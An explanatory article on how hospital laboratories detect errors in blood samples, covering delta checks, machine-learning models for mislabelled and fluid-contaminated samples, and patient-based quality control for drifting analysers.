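# Machine learning that flags anomalies in hospital samples and reports, and how it can be misled

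## What counts as an anomaly in a hospital sample or report, and who looks for it?

An anomaly is a result, sample, image or report that does not fit expectations. The cause may be a mistake, a disease or tampering. A laboratory result may be wrong because the tube holds another patient's blood, fluid from a drip has diluted the sample, or the analyser has drifted from its calibration. Laboratories have long searched for such faults with fixed rules and human review. More recently, researchers have added machine learning, software that derives its rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Similar tools examine medical images and written reports.

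### The path of a blood sample

A potassium test is a good example because a high level can disturb the heart's rhythm and many things besides illness can raise the measured value. The test begins when a clinician orders it in the hospital information system, the software that holds the patient's records. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* (Mrazek, Lippi and colleagues, 2020) describes what can go wrong from this step onward. The clinician may select the wrong patient or an unsuitable test, and a request can get lost.

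A nurse or phlebotomist then identifies the patient, draws the blood and labels the tube, usually with a barcode that links it to the order. In one observational study, staff did not follow the guideline procedure for identifying the patient in up to 16% of cases. When they labelled tubes after the draw, they did so away from the patient nearly a third of the time. These lapses can lead to wrong blood in tube (WBIT), in which the blood is not from the patient named on the label. The barcode still scans correctly, so no system records the swap.

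Clenching a fist while blood is drawn can raise the potassium result. Traces of potassium-EDTA, an anticoagulant in tubes meant for other tests, can also raise it, and they lower the calcium result because EDTA binds calcium. Blood drawn near an infusion contains some of the infused fluid, and laboratories reject up to 2.2% of samples for that reason.

Delay, heat and jolting in a pneumatic tube system can all alter a sample in transit, but hospitals record little about this stage. In a European survey on coagulation testing, only 42% of laboratories monitored temperature during transport, and the time of collection is often missing too.

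When the tube arrives, staff register it in the laboratory information system (LIS), which receives orders, stores results and sends reports to the patient record. A centrifuge separates the cells from the fluid. Red cells that have burst (haemolysis) release potassium into that fluid. Mrazek and colleagues cite one comparison in which haemolysis affected 14.6% of samples drawn through intravenous catheters and 2.7% of those drawn with butterfly needles. Many analysers measure haemolysis optically, though 30% of laboratories in another European survey judged it only by eye.

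The analyser measures the potassium and passes the number to the LIS. The instrument can malfunction, and for some tests antibodies in the patient's blood interfere with the measurement. Where staff still type results by hand, they sometimes mistype them. Software rules or staff then decide whether to release the result, and the report goes to the clinician, who may receive up to 1,000 results a week. Even a correct result may not be acted on. In one outpatient clinic, 2% of potassium prescriptions went to patients with a current or earlier potassium of 5.3 mmol/L or more, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had contacted these patients.

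### How many errors arise before analysis

The pre-analytical phase is everything that happens before the measurement. Published estimates of its share of all laboratory errors run from 68 to 98%. The low figure comes from *Mistakes in a stat laboratory* (Plebani and Carraro, 1997), which found 189 mistakes in 40,490 analyses over three months in four departments of a Padua hospital. The high figure comes from Lin's *Pre-analytical phase errors constitute the vast majority of errors*, which counted 87,317 errors among 37.7 million results at a core laboratory between January 2022 and May 2023.

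The definition of an error explains some of the gap. Haemolysis made up 69.6% of Lin's errors, and without it the pre-analytical share falls from 98.4% to 94.6%. The search method probably explains more. Lin drew on technologists' interventions, incident reports and automated reports from the laboratory information system. These sources record thousands of spoiled tubes but are unlikely to record a result sent to the wrong place. Post-analytical errors made up 1.1% of Lin's total and 18.5% of Padua's.

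Overall error rates vary even more widely. *Clinical chemistry laboratory errors at St. Paul's Hospital Millennium Medical College*, from Addis Ababa, gives a rate of 33.1%, whereas Plebani and Carraro found mistakes in 0.47% of analyses. The largest group of errors in the Addis Ababa study was tubes containing too little blood. The studies measure different quantities, so an average of their rates would mean little.

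In incident reports from a Utrecht hospital, the most common kind of error was the least likely to cause serious harm. Van Moll, Egberts and colleagues (2023), in *The Nature, Causes, and Clinical Impact of Errors*, classified 327 voluntary reports, of which 252 (77.1%) involved pre-analytical errors. Ten of those 252 errors (4%) had major or disastrous consequences, compared with 8 of 44 analytical errors (18%) and 7 of 26 post-analytical errors (27%). A spoiled sample often stops or delays the test, whereas a wrong result can affect treatment. Staff choose what to report, so these proportions are rough.

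### Error, disease and tampering

One of the Utrecht reports concerns a baby whose lipase, an enzyme that rises when the pancreas is inflamed, went from 51 one day to 858 the next. Doctors suspected pancreatitis and started giving extra fluids. An ultrasound showed no sign of it, and the following day's lipase was 41. When the laboratory reanalysed the suspect sample, the result was 28. The doctors could not tell from the 858 alone whether it was an error or a sign of disease, so they needed a scan and a second measurement.

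A high potassium result can also come from either disease or a problem with the sample. Kidney failure raises the level in the body, while haemolysis, the bursting of red cells, can raise it in the tube alone. Disease itself can also cause a false result. In leukaemia, an extremely high white cell count can raise the measured potassium even though the level in the body is normal, which doctors call pseudohyperkalaemia. Treating these patients to lower their potassium could be dangerous.

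Deliberate tampering can produce any of these patterns. Someone might alter the sample, the stored number or the text of the report. The result need not look different from one caused by an accident or an illness, because tampering is distinguished by intent, which a laboratory result does not record.

A tool built to catch errors may miss deliberate tampering. Developers train such tools to recognize the marks that accidents leave, such as potassium rising while calcium falls, or many values changing at once because two patients' tubes were swapped. They often create the training examples by swapping stored results at random or by calculating how a given amount of infusion fluid would change a sample. A person with access to the record need not leave the same marks. They could choose a plausible value, adjust related values to agree with it, or make the change after the check has run. Careless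 tampering might still trigger an alarm meant for contamination. This reasoning is based on how the tools are built and doesn't show that anyone has tampered with results this way in a hospital.

### The checks that came before machine learning

The oldest routine safeguard is the control sample, a material of known concentration that staff run through the analyser at set times. If the reading falls outside its limits, the laboratory stops and investigates. Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria (2024), in *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control*, point out that a fault may go unnoticed for hours until the next control run, and staff may then have to repeat every analysis since the last good run. A brief fault can begin and end between runs. Staff also can't use control samples to detect problems with patients' tubes, because the control samples never passed through a ward.

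Laboratories compare a patient's result with two kinds of fixed limits. A reference interval covers the central 95% of a healthy population, so about one healthy person in twenty falls outside it on any given test. Critical values lie further outside the interval and require urgent medical attention. Neither limit detects a swapped tube if both patients' results are normal.

A delta check compares the new result with the same patient's previous one. According to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*, Nosanchuk and Gottman proposed it in 1974 to find misidentified specimens, and Ladenson then moved the comparison to a computer. The usual measure is the percentage change, and laboratories set the limit in more than one way. One common choice is the reference change value (RCV), the largest change that ordinary variation would explain 95% of the time:

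RCV = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVa² + CVi²)

CVa is the imprecision of the analyser and CVi is the natural variation within one person, both as percentages. The formula includes √2 because both measurements vary. For creatinine, a marker of kidney function, *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* (Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues, 2026) gives a CVa of 2.5% and a CVi of about 4.7%, which puts the limit near 15%. *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory* (Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro, 2021) instead uses the 5th and 95th percentiles of the changes observed between patients' consecutive results. By definition, such limits flag roughly one ordinary pair in ten for each test.

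The check works best for tests whose results stay steady in each person but differ between people, such as the mean volume of red cells, because a sample from the wrong person then stands out. The Croatian society for laboratory medicine, in its *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (2025), advises laboratories to reserve delta checks for tests that have this property and that clinicians order often. A failed check means either that the patient has changed or that something is wrong with the sample, according to the society's earlier guidance, *Post-analytical laboratory work*. Yilmaz and colleagues add that failures in one patient after another may point to a problem with the analyser. The check cannot be used for a patient with no earlier result.

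Autoverification software combines such rules. It releases a result without human review if the result passes every rule, and otherwise holds it for a person to check. Under the Croatian recommendations, a person reviews every critical value. Reviewers can consider the patient's diagnosis and treatment, and Mrazek and colleagues report that up to 85% of recorded identification errors are found before anyone outside the laboratory sees the result. They also describe manual review as slow and almost subjective. Lorde and colleagues report that laboratory workload grows by 8 to 10% a year, which leaves less time for each result.

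### What machine learning adds

In supervised classification, an algorithm learns to sort new cases from examples labelled with the right answer. Baron and colleagues, whose work Lorde and colleagues review, used this method to find glucose results that were high only because sugar-containing infusion fluid had entered the tube. Experts labelled six months of results above 28 mmol/L as contaminated or genuine. A decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, was then used to identify the two most useful signs of contamination: glucose above 44 mmol/L and an anion gap of 15 mmol/L or less. The anion gap is the difference between the main positive and negative ions in the blood. It often rises in a true diabetic emergency because acids build up, so a lower gap helps distinguish contamination from disease. In use at the laboratory, the resulting rule caught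 14 of 43 contaminated samples and raised no false alarms.

Unsupervised anomaly detection needs no labels. The algorithm learns how results usually vary together and flags combinations that don't fit, even when each value looks acceptable alone. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes one such model, which Spies and colleagues built from a very large set of routine blood panels. It detected infusion-fluid contamination that the laboratory had missed. The approach can in principle detect faults that nobody thought to label, but it will also flag patients with rare diseases, because their results are unusual too.

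Language models learn from large collections of text and produce text in response to a request. They suit written reports, where a fault may be in the wording, but researchers have also tried them on numbers. Spies and colleagues found that trained healthcare professionals were better than GPT-4 at recognising simulated infusion-fluid contamination. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result is weak evidence of how newer models would perform.

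### How to judge an alert

Sensitivity is the share of true errors that a tool flags. Baron's rule caught 14 of 43, a sensitivity of 33%. Specificity is the share of sound samples that it leaves alone, which in that case was 100%. Prevalence is the share of all samples that contain the error. Together they determine the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

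Suppose a tool has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and one sample in 1,000 is mislabelled. Among 100,000 samples, the tool finds 99 of the 100 errors. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 correctly labelled samples, or 999. Its positive predictive value (PPV) is 99 / 1,098, about 9%, so staff would investigate about ten false alarms for each real error. Specificity of 99.9% would raise the PPV to about 50%. Researchers often test mix-up models on data in which half the samples carry a simulated error, and on such data the original tool's PPV would be 99%.

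Overall accuracy can mislead in the same way, since a tool that never raised an alert would classify 99.9% of these samples correctly. Graham and colleagues tested a WBIT model at a simulated low prevalence, and Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad report that its PPV ranged from 0.01 to 0.67, depending on how high a score was required to raise an alert. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more mislabelled tubes.

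## How do models find mislabelled and contaminated blood samples?

A conventional delta check compares one test at a time. Suppose a tube labelled for one patient holds her neighbour's blood, and both women have a haemoglobin near 10 g/dL. The check finds almost no change and the result passes. A multi-analyte delta check looks at the changes in several tests together, and two people are much less likely to match on all of them. (An analyte is anything the laboratory measures in a sample.)

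G2 Intelligence's *AI May Cut ‘Wrong Blood in Tube’ Errors* (2018) reported an early proof of concept that used machine learning for this comparison. Many later models use the complete blood count, a routine test that counts red cells, white cells and platelets and measures haemoglobin and red cell size. In a Clinical Chemistry podcast interview, *A machine learning model for the routine detection of wrong blood* (2023), Christopher-John Farrell, a chemical pathologist at Liverpool Hospital in Sydney, said the models tend to do better on blood counts than on general biochemistry.

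### From two blood counts to a score

For *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* (2025), Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues started with 799,721 samples from 154,998 patients at a hospital in Detmold, Germany. They kept only blood counts that included all nine standard values.

The researchers first paired each blood count with the same patient's previous one if the two were no more than 30 days apart. These pairs served as examples of correct labelling. Hospital records rarely mark swaps, so the researchers created examples by exchanging the newer counts of two patients from the same ward whose samples dated from the same 24 hours. They repeated this until about half of the pairs contained counts from two different people.

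The researchers subtracted the earlier values from the later ones, which gave nine differences for every pair, and they trained a random forest on these differences. A random forest averages the answers of many decision trees, each built from a different random selection of the data, into a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the two samples are more likely to come from different people. The researchers kept the last 316 days of data for testing.

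The last step is to choose the score at which the laboratory raises an alert. Sürmeli and colleagues mostly used 0.5.

Suppose a patient's blood on Monday has a haemoglobin of 10.2 g/dL and an average red cell volume of 84 femtolitres. Tuesday's tube gives 10.0 g/dL and 97 femtolitres. The haemoglobin has changed by only 2%, so a delta check on haemoglobin alone would pass Tuesday's tube. But average red cell volume doesn't normally rise by 13 femtolitres overnight, so a multi-analyte model would give the pair a high anomaly score.

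Some other teams also give the model the patient's age and sex, the time between samples or the percentage change in each value. Farrell's group used extreme gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It can also work when some values are missing, which is useful because laboratories don't measure the same values in every sample.

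### Why red-cell size carries most of the signal

Sürmeli and colleagues trained a model on each combination of the nine values to find out which ones it needed. Mean corpuscular volume (MCV), the average size of a red cell, gave 83% accuracy alone, compared with 76% for haemoglobin. MCV together with red cell distribution width (RDW), which measures how much the cells differ in size, gave 89%. All nine values gave 94%, but most measures of performance stopped improving after six values.

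Both values are steady enough within one person for ordinary delta checks. Red cells circulate for about four months, so their average size (MCV) changes slowly. Haemoglobin can fall within hours if a patient bleeds, and an infection can quickly raise the white cell count, so a large change in either one is weaker evidence of a swap. In the Detmold data, the standard deviation of MCV across samples was 7.4 femtolitres, so two patients chosen at random will often differ by several femtolitres.

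The method can miss a swap when two patients have similar red cells, because their samples differ so little that they look like they came from one person. Sürmeli and colleagues found that most of their missed swaps involved such pairs. Adding more values catches some of these swaps, but not all.

### Comparisons with laboratory staff

Farrell first compared models with people in *Identifying mislabelled samples* (2021), using electrolyte, urea and creatinine results with mislabelling simulated by computer. He trained eight models on 127,256 sets of current and previous results and asked laboratory staff to review 500 sets from the test data. The staff were right 77.8% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best model, a neural network, and 86.5% for a simple decision tree. PSNet's *Machine learning models outperform manual result review* summarises a later comparison on blood counts, in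 which the models again outperformed staff, with higher accuracy, sensitivity and specificity.

Farrell also had staff look at the model's prediction, review the results themselves and then give their own answer. He had expected this to work better than either staff or the model alone, but performance fell back towards that of staff working without a model. He concluded that the model should flag samples for investigation by itself.

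These experiments measured how well people judge results from the numbers alone. Staff in a working laboratory can also phone the ward or ask for another sample. They almost never see a swap, though, and Farrell says that staff who come across a handful in a year are doing well. The results support using a model to choose which samples to investigate, but someone still has to find out whether a flagged tube holds the wrong blood.

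### How rare errors produce false alarms

In Farrell's early simulations, half of the samples were swaps. For a rate closer to that of a hospital, apply the PPV formula given earlier to a laboratory that receives 100,000 samples, 50 of them swaps, and uses a model with 90% sensitivity. It will find 45 swaps and miss five. The number of false alerts depends on its specificity:

| Specificity | Swaps found | False alerts | PPV |
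|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 45 | about 1,000 | about 4% |
| 99.9% | 45 | about 100 | about 31% |
| 99.99% | 45 | about 10 | about 82% |

At 99% specificity, staff would investigate about 23 alerts for each real swap. Perfect sensitivity would catch only five more swaps and raise the PPV from 4.3% to 4.8%. A small gain in specificity would raise it far more, because nearly all samples are correctly labelled.

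Nobody knows the true rate of swaps, and published estimates differ more than tenfold. Farrell uses 0.03%. Sürmeli and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.432%, with laboratories having detected only about a quarter of those swaps, and assume 0.5% in their own calculations. At 0.5%, their nine-value model has a PPV of about 17% when its threshold is set to catch 80% of swaps. At 0.05%, the rate in the table, its PPV would be about 2%. They say even the higher PPV may not yet be good enough for clinical use, because staff who see too many false alerts may start to ignore the real ones.

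### Twenty-two weeks of real samples

Farrell calculated that only 3% of the flags from his best simulated model would be correct in practice, even with sensitivity and specificity of about 99%. He and his colleagues then developed a model for routine use, which they describe in *A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection* (2023). They trained it on 135,128 current and previous blood count results and ran it for 22 weeks at a public hospital on 38,187 new counts, all of which had already passed the laboratory's usual checks.

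Each week the team investigated only the five samples with the highest scores. They tested the blood group and other inherited markers on the red cells, and compared the current sample with the patient's previous one. Of the 110 samples investigated, 12 were swaps, a PPV of 10.9%. Farrell says this was six times the rate at which standard procedures found swaps.

This is better evidence than any simulation, because the swaps were real, existing checks had missed them, and the blood group tests did not depend on the model. The team found twelve swaps in 38,187 counts, or about one in 3,200. They did not test the other 38,077 samples, so the true number may be higher, and the share of all swaps that the model found is unknown.

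Ranking samples at the end of the week is too late to stop a wrong result from reaching a doctor. Farrell's team therefore proposed two fixed thresholds that could work as each result arrives. The more sensitive one keeps the PPV above 10%, which Farrell thinks might suit transfusion departments. The stricter one flags only four samples in 10,000, has a PPV of 60% and finds three quarters of the swaps that the sensitive one finds. On 38,187 counts, that would mean about 15 alerts, of which about nine would be swaps. With so few alerts, the true PPV could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. Farrell says that the thresholds rest on relatively little data and need checking elsewhere.

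The team had trained and tested the model at the same hospital, so they did not know how much retraining it would need at another laboratory. Farrell's IT department also told him that connecting the model to the existing systems in real time would take a lot of time and money.

### The model at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia

Children are harder to check because their blood values can change quickly, especially in the first days of life. *Optimized Delta Check Rules for Detecting Misidentified Specimens in Children* (2020) found that ordinary delta checks performed poorly in children and raised many false alarms. Brendan Graham, a data scientist at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, and colleagues there tested whether a multi-analyte model could do better.

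The team simulated swaps between children in the same department whose samples dated from about the same time. Half of the training samples contained a swap. For a more realistic test, the team removed all but three swaps from a separate set of about 11,000 samples. In a 2024 conference talk, Graham reported the results at several alert thresholds. At 0.95, the model found all three swaps but also raised 61 false alerts, so its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that were real swaps, was about 0.05. At 0.99, the PPV was just under 0.09. A still higher threshold raised it to 0.21, with about 11 false alerts alongside the three swaps. Above that threshold, the model began to miss one of the three.

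The team's target was for about 20% of alerts to be correct, which Graham said was what clinicians wanted in *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood* (2025), a Clinical Chemistry podcast episode on the finished study. The PPV range of 0.01 to 0.67 given earlier applies to blood counts that include a breakdown of white cell types. For counts without it, Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad give an upper figure of 0.75. Both the 4% and the 31% in the worked example fall inside this range, so the threshold alone can determine whether staff ignore an alert or act on it. The higher values need caution because one extra false alert can change the PPV considerably in a set with only three swaps.

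Several years earlier, the hospital had begun requiring staff to scan barcodes on both the patient and the tube when they drew blood. The researchers also tested the model on records from before and after this change. On the earlier records, the model predicted swaps at about the rate reported in the literature. On the later records, it predicted none in the first analysis and a few in a later analysis with more data, still significantly fewer than before the change. Stephen Master, the hospital's chief of laboratory medicine, regards the drop as strong support for the model. The drop suggests that the model responds to real swaps, although it cannot confirm any single prediction.

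Public accounts differ on whether the hospital uses the model for patient care. According to PyVideo's description of Graham's talk, *A Machine Learning Approach to Protect Patients from Blood Tube Mix-Ups*, the team "developed and deployed" the model. In the talk, Graham said they still had to work out how to connect it to the laboratory's software and where an alert should appear. He mentioned an internal server that would host the model, and "deployed" may refer to that. In March 2025, Master told Clinical Chemistry that putting the model into the clinical workflow was "still a work in progress". None of these accounts reports alerts reaching staff during patient care, or any effect on patients.

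### Simulated swaps and real ones

Researchers simulate swaps because they need thousands of examples and hospitals recognise very few real ones. Farrell compares training a model on these simulated swaps to giving it thousands of years of human experience. The more closely the simulated swaps resemble real ones, the more the model learns from them.

The simplest way to simulate swapped samples is to exchange results at random across a hospital. A newborn might then receive the blood count of an 80-year-old, a mistake that is easy to spot and unlikely to happen. Real mix-ups tend to involve patients who are close together, and patients on the same ward may have similar illnesses and treatment, so the Detmold and Philadelphia teams both matched patients by place and time. Sürmeli and colleagues note that other studies have reported an area under the ROC curve above 99.99%, compared with at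 most 97.93% in theirs. This measure is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen swap a higher score than a randomly chosen correct sample. Different ways of simulating swaps may explain part of the gap, but nobody has tested this systematically.

The examples of correct labelling also contain errors, because some pairs that researchers treat as coming from one patient will include swaps that the hospital never noticed. The model then learns to treat those differences as normal, and in testing, a correct alert on such a pair counts as a false one. Sürmeli and colleagues assumed that their training data had no unnoticed swaps, though they thought it probably had some.

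Jordi Tortosa-Carreres and colleagues in Spain included real swaps in a 2025 study. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad cite it as a sign of progress towards broader validation. The team trained their model on 324 cases and tested it on two external groups of 800 and 460 cases. Swaps made up 5% of each group, half real and half simulated. Sensitivity was at least 90% and specificity 98 to 99%.

These are good results on patients the model had not learned from, but the two groups together contained only about 30 real swaps. Someone had already identified those swaps, so they may be easier to detect than the ones everyone missed. The 5% swap rate is also a hundred times higher than the rate in the worked example, which was 50 in 100,000. A model with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a PPV of about 83% at the higher rate, compared with 4% at the lower one.

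Performance can also change between laboratories. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe work by Seok and colleagues on tumour markers, substances in the blood that doctors use to follow some cancers. The group developed its models on 397,751 results and tested them on 215,339 more from three independent laboratories. The models did better than conventional delta checks, but their performance varied between markers and laboratories.

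More trials on real samples would help, but a suspected swap is hard to confirm afterwards. Sürmeli and colleagues list several ways to try:

- A laboratory can ask the doctor whether the patient's condition explains the change, but the answer may be unclear when the change is small.
- It can check other tubes from the same blood draw, but those may be correct even if one tube is not.
- It can compare blood groups, although two patients may share a group and the laboratory may have discarded the earlier sample.
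- It can ask for a new sample and run the model again, which brings back the model's own limits.

### Patients without a recent blood count

Like the ordinary delta check, these models need an earlier result. The Philadelphia model covers only inpatients who have had a blood count within the past seven days, so it doesn't check samples from patients who have just arrived in the emergency department or outpatients having a first blood test. In the Detmold data, 32% of the samples left after filtering came more than a month after the patient's previous one, too late for the researchers to pair them.

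A short time limit makes the comparison more reliable but excludes more patients. Studies have used limits of 6, 7, 10 and 30 days, and Sürmeli and colleagues say that researchers often choose the limit arbitrarily or to suit the laboratory. A team could estimate the missing values in an incomplete blood count or use a model that works without them, but neither approach helps when a patient has no earlier blood count.

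A large difference also doesn't show which of the two tubes is wrong. If Monday's tube held another patient's blood and Tuesday's was correct, the alert would appear on Tuesday. Farrell's team tested both samples for this reason.

Transfusion can make a correctly labelled sample look like a swap, because donated red cells mix with the patient's own and can change the average cell size. Sürmeli and colleagues left out samples taken within 90 days after a transfusion. Their results therefore provide little evidence about patients who receive blood often, for whom a mislabelled tube could be especially dangerous.

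### How dilution gives away a contaminated sample

Intravenous fluid contains no blood cells, so if it makes up 13% of a sample, the haemoglobin, platelet count and white cell count will all read about 13% too low. A patient with a true haemoglobin of 8.0 g/dL would have a result just under 7, the most common threshold for a red cell transfusion. When someone draws the next sample properly, the values return to where they were. The transfusion medicine association AABB (2025) describes the typical sign as a haemoglobin that falls unexpectedly and recovers without treatment.

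Saline contamination dilutes the cells but has little effect on their size, so mean corpuscular volume (MCV), the best clue to a swap, is much less useful here. The important clue is that several counts fall by the same proportion and then recover together.

Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, trained models to recognise this pattern at the University of Utah and Washington University in St. Louis. They used groups of three consecutive counts from one patient, with the first and third no more than 48 hours from the second. In half of the training groups, they reduced all the values in the second count by the same proportion, as added fluid would. They also diluted real blood samples to check that this calculation was realistic. The models used haemoglobin, platelets and white cells, along with the changes between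 the first and second counts and between the second and third.

On simulated contamination, the models were nearly perfect, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.98 and 0.99. The areas fell only slightly, to 0.97 and 0.96, when the researchers tested the models on 1,000 real groups of counts from each hospital, which experts had already reviewed. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the balance between PPV and sensitivity, fell much further, from 0.99 to 0.72 in Utah and 0.62 in St. Louis. Part of this fall is due to prevalence, since half of the simulated samples were contaminated but only a few per cent of the real ones were.

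The researchers chose a threshold that kept the positive predictive value (PPV) at about 81%. At that setting, the models found 40% of the contaminated samples in Utah and 35% in St. Louis. The experts' labels are uncertain because a large volume of fluid also dilutes the blood in a patient's body, and the counts may then fall and recover in much the same way as they do when a sample is contaminated.

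Maucione and colleagues then applied the models to all eligible blood counts from 2024 and flagged 2.0% in Utah and 2.3% in St. Louis. The true share of contaminated samples is probably higher, because the models missed more than half of them in the expert review. If sensitivity and PPV were the same over the whole year as in that review, the share would be roughly 4 to 5%. An earlier expert review by the same group estimated about 4%. The hospitals had reported every flagged count to the patient's record without a comment.

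Chemistry panels, a separate blood test, gave some support. In St. Louis, 4,143 of the more heavily diluted blood counts had a matching panel taken within five minutes, and 82% of those panels also showed signs of contamination. Staff had probably drawn both tubes from the same place in the same way.

### Potentially unnecessary transfusions

The researchers called a transfusion potentially unnecessary if the model had flagged the blood count before it, the haemoglobin afterwards was above 8 g/dL, and that later value was higher than both earlier ones. The last two conditions were meant to exclude patients who had really lost blood or who might have needed a transfusion anyway.

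In Utah, 686 transfusions met the conditions, which was 9% of those with all three blood counts and about 5% of all those extracted from the records. In St. Louis, 1,690 did, which was 6% and about 4%. Expert reviewers agreed with the rule in 158 of 165 cases, but the team had developed the rule on the same set of cases, so agreement may be lower on new ones.

Transfusion also makes contamination harder to recognise, because donated red cells raise the next haemoglobin result just as recovery from dilution does. Among patients who received blood between the current and the later count, only about 55% of the model's contamination alerts in Utah and 53% in St. Louis were correct. The additional conditions remove some of these errors, but the figures are still estimates from records, and nobody has shown that 6 to 9% of these patients would have gone without blood if the laboratory had caught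 the contamination.

### Why the method cannot yet prevent a transfusion

A fall in haemoglobin may mean that a patient is bleeding or that fluid has diluted the sample. The next count helps to tell the two apart, because diluted values recover when the next sample is clean. But the doctor has to decide whether to give blood before that count is available, so the model can identify a questionable transfusion only after it has happened.

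The method also needs both an earlier and a later count, which limits its coverage. Only 38% of the blood counts in Utah and 46% of those in St. Louis had both within 48 hours. This requirement probably excludes most outpatients. For now, a hospital could use the method to find out how often contamination happens and whether better training in drawing blood reduces it.

A real-time model could use only the current and earlier results. The published accuracy figures don't apply to such a model because they depend partly on the later count. The change in haemoglobin after the current sample was one of the strongest signals. Maucione also told ConsultantLive that the PPV would have to improve before a hospital could use a model to delay the release of blood. Wrongly withholding blood from a bleeding patient could be more dangerous than an unnecessary transfusion.

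Her team proposes running a model on live samples and testing suspicious ones straight away. If the contaminating fluid contained dextrose, a form of glucose, a very high glucose reading from the same tube would confirm the contamination without waiting for another blood draw.

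## How do models spot a drifting analyser and decide which results to release?

A drifting analyser alters the results of everyone whose blood it measures, unlike fluid from a drip, which affects only one patient's. Each result may still look reasonable. If a patient's true sodium is 139 mmol/L and the analyser reads 2 mmol/L too high, the report will show 141, well within the usual reference interval of about 135 to 145.

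Staff check for drift with control samples, but only at set times. According to *Clustering of patient-derived laboratory data* (2026), deteriorating reagents and worn parts can cause a slow bias so small that it goes undetected by control samples for long periods.

Patient-based real-time quality control (PBRTQC) uses patients' own results as a further check on the analyser. *A Two-Tier Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Program Integrating K-Means Department Stratification* (2026) traces the idea to the "average of normals", which Hoffmann and Waid proposed in 1965. One patient's sodium result reveals little about the analyser. But the average over many patients in a busy laboratory stays fairly steady from day to day, so a sudden rise may mean the analyser is at fault.

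### From a moving average to an alarm

The simplest form of PBRTQC is a moving average, the mean of the last N results, which software updates whenever a new result arrives. Many laboratories prefer an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), in which the newest result counts most and older ones gradually fade:

z(t) = λx(t) + (1 − λ)z(t−1)

Here x(t) is the new result, z(t−1) is the average before it arrived, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.05, each new result makes up 5% of the updated average.

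Suppose the average sodium has settled at 140 mmol/L, the alarm limits are 139 and 141, and the analyser starts reading 2 mmol/L too high. If we ignore the differences between patients, every result is now 142. The average rises to 140.1 after the first patient and 140.8 after the tenth. After n patients it has risen by

2 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

This comes to 0.97 after 13 patients and 1.02 after 14, so the alarm goes off at the fourteenth patient. A plain moving average over 39 results, which has a comparable memory, would need 20 patients to trigger the alarm.

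Results vary between real patients, which makes detection slower. If single sodium results have a standard deviation of 3 mmol/L, the EWMA has a standard deviation of 3 × √(λ/(2 − λ)), or about 0.48 mmol/L. Assuming the results are normally distributed and independent, the average would then be outside the limits nearly 4% of the time even with nothing wrong. To reduce that to 0.1%, the laboratory would have to widen the limits to about 1.6 mmol/L from the baseline, and the same bias would then take about 31 patients to detect.

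Laboratories that use patient-based real-time quality control (PBRTQC) still need control samples, including to check the analyser after maintenance or recalibration. Lorde and colleagues explain that PBRTQC is unsuitable for tests that produce few results or that give a category instead of a number. Most PBRTQC methods also miss an error that affects a single sample, because one result barely moves the average.

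### Predicting each patient's result

The average can also move because the patients have changed. If a hospital holds its kidney clinic on Tuesdays, the average creatinine will rise that day even though the analyser is working properly. Wider limits would prevent these false alarms but also let more real drift go undetected.

Machine learning can correct for differences between patients. A model predicts each result from details such as age, sex, ward and diagnosis, and sometimes from other tests on the same sample. The software subtracts the prediction from the measured value and monitors the difference, called the residual. For example, a model might expect a creatinine of 400 µmol/L in a dialysis patient and 80 in an eye clinic patient. If the analyser measures 410 and 85, the results differ by 325, but the residuals are only 10 and 5.

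Less variation allows narrower limits. In the sodium example, a model that reduced the standard deviation from 3 to 2 mmol/L would cut the number of patients needed to detect the drift from about 31 to about 15, at the same false-alarm rate.

Duan and colleagues tested this approach in 2021 with a regression model, which estimates how much each patient detail raises or lowers the result. It used sex, department, diagnosis and whether the patient was staying in hospital. They added a constant error to stored results and counted how many patients it affected before each method raised an alarm. Lorde and colleagues give the averages for the best method of each kind, with the error set at the largest amount that the researchers considered allowable:

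| Test | Allowable error | Patients affected, ordinary PBRTQC | Patients affected, with regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 2% | 83.4 | 56.5 |
| Chloride | 5% | 11.0 | 7.5 |
| ALT (a liver enzyme) | 16% | 126.0 | 51.5 |
| Creatinine | 12% | 199.8 | 56.2 |

The improvement was greatest for creatinine and ALT, probably because both vary widely with disease, whereas the body keeps sodium and chloride within a narrow range. None of the methods was good at finding random errors in single results.

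Time can also be a useful input, since doctors order tests for different patients at different hours. Sampson and colleagues (2016) predicted each of 14 chemistry results from the other 13 and combined the prediction with the time of day and day of the week. This method found 98% of simulated albumin errors, compared with 61% for a simpler version that used only the test results. Predicting one test from others can miss a fault that shifts several results together, because the prediction shifts too and the residual may stay small.

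### Simulated drift at eleven hospitals

A model trained at one hospital may depend on that hospital's wards and habits. Liang and colleagues therefore developed theirs with data from eight hospitals and tested it at three others. The training data included about 3.1 million chemistry results and 6.8 million blood count results, covering ten tests in all.

A decision tree used inputs including age, sex, diagnosis, department, sampling time and the make of the analyser to produce an adjusted value, which was monitored with an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA). Unlike a linear regression, a tree can represent effects that depend on one another, such as age mattering more on one ward than another. To simulate drift, the researchers changed stored results by between −50% and +50%.

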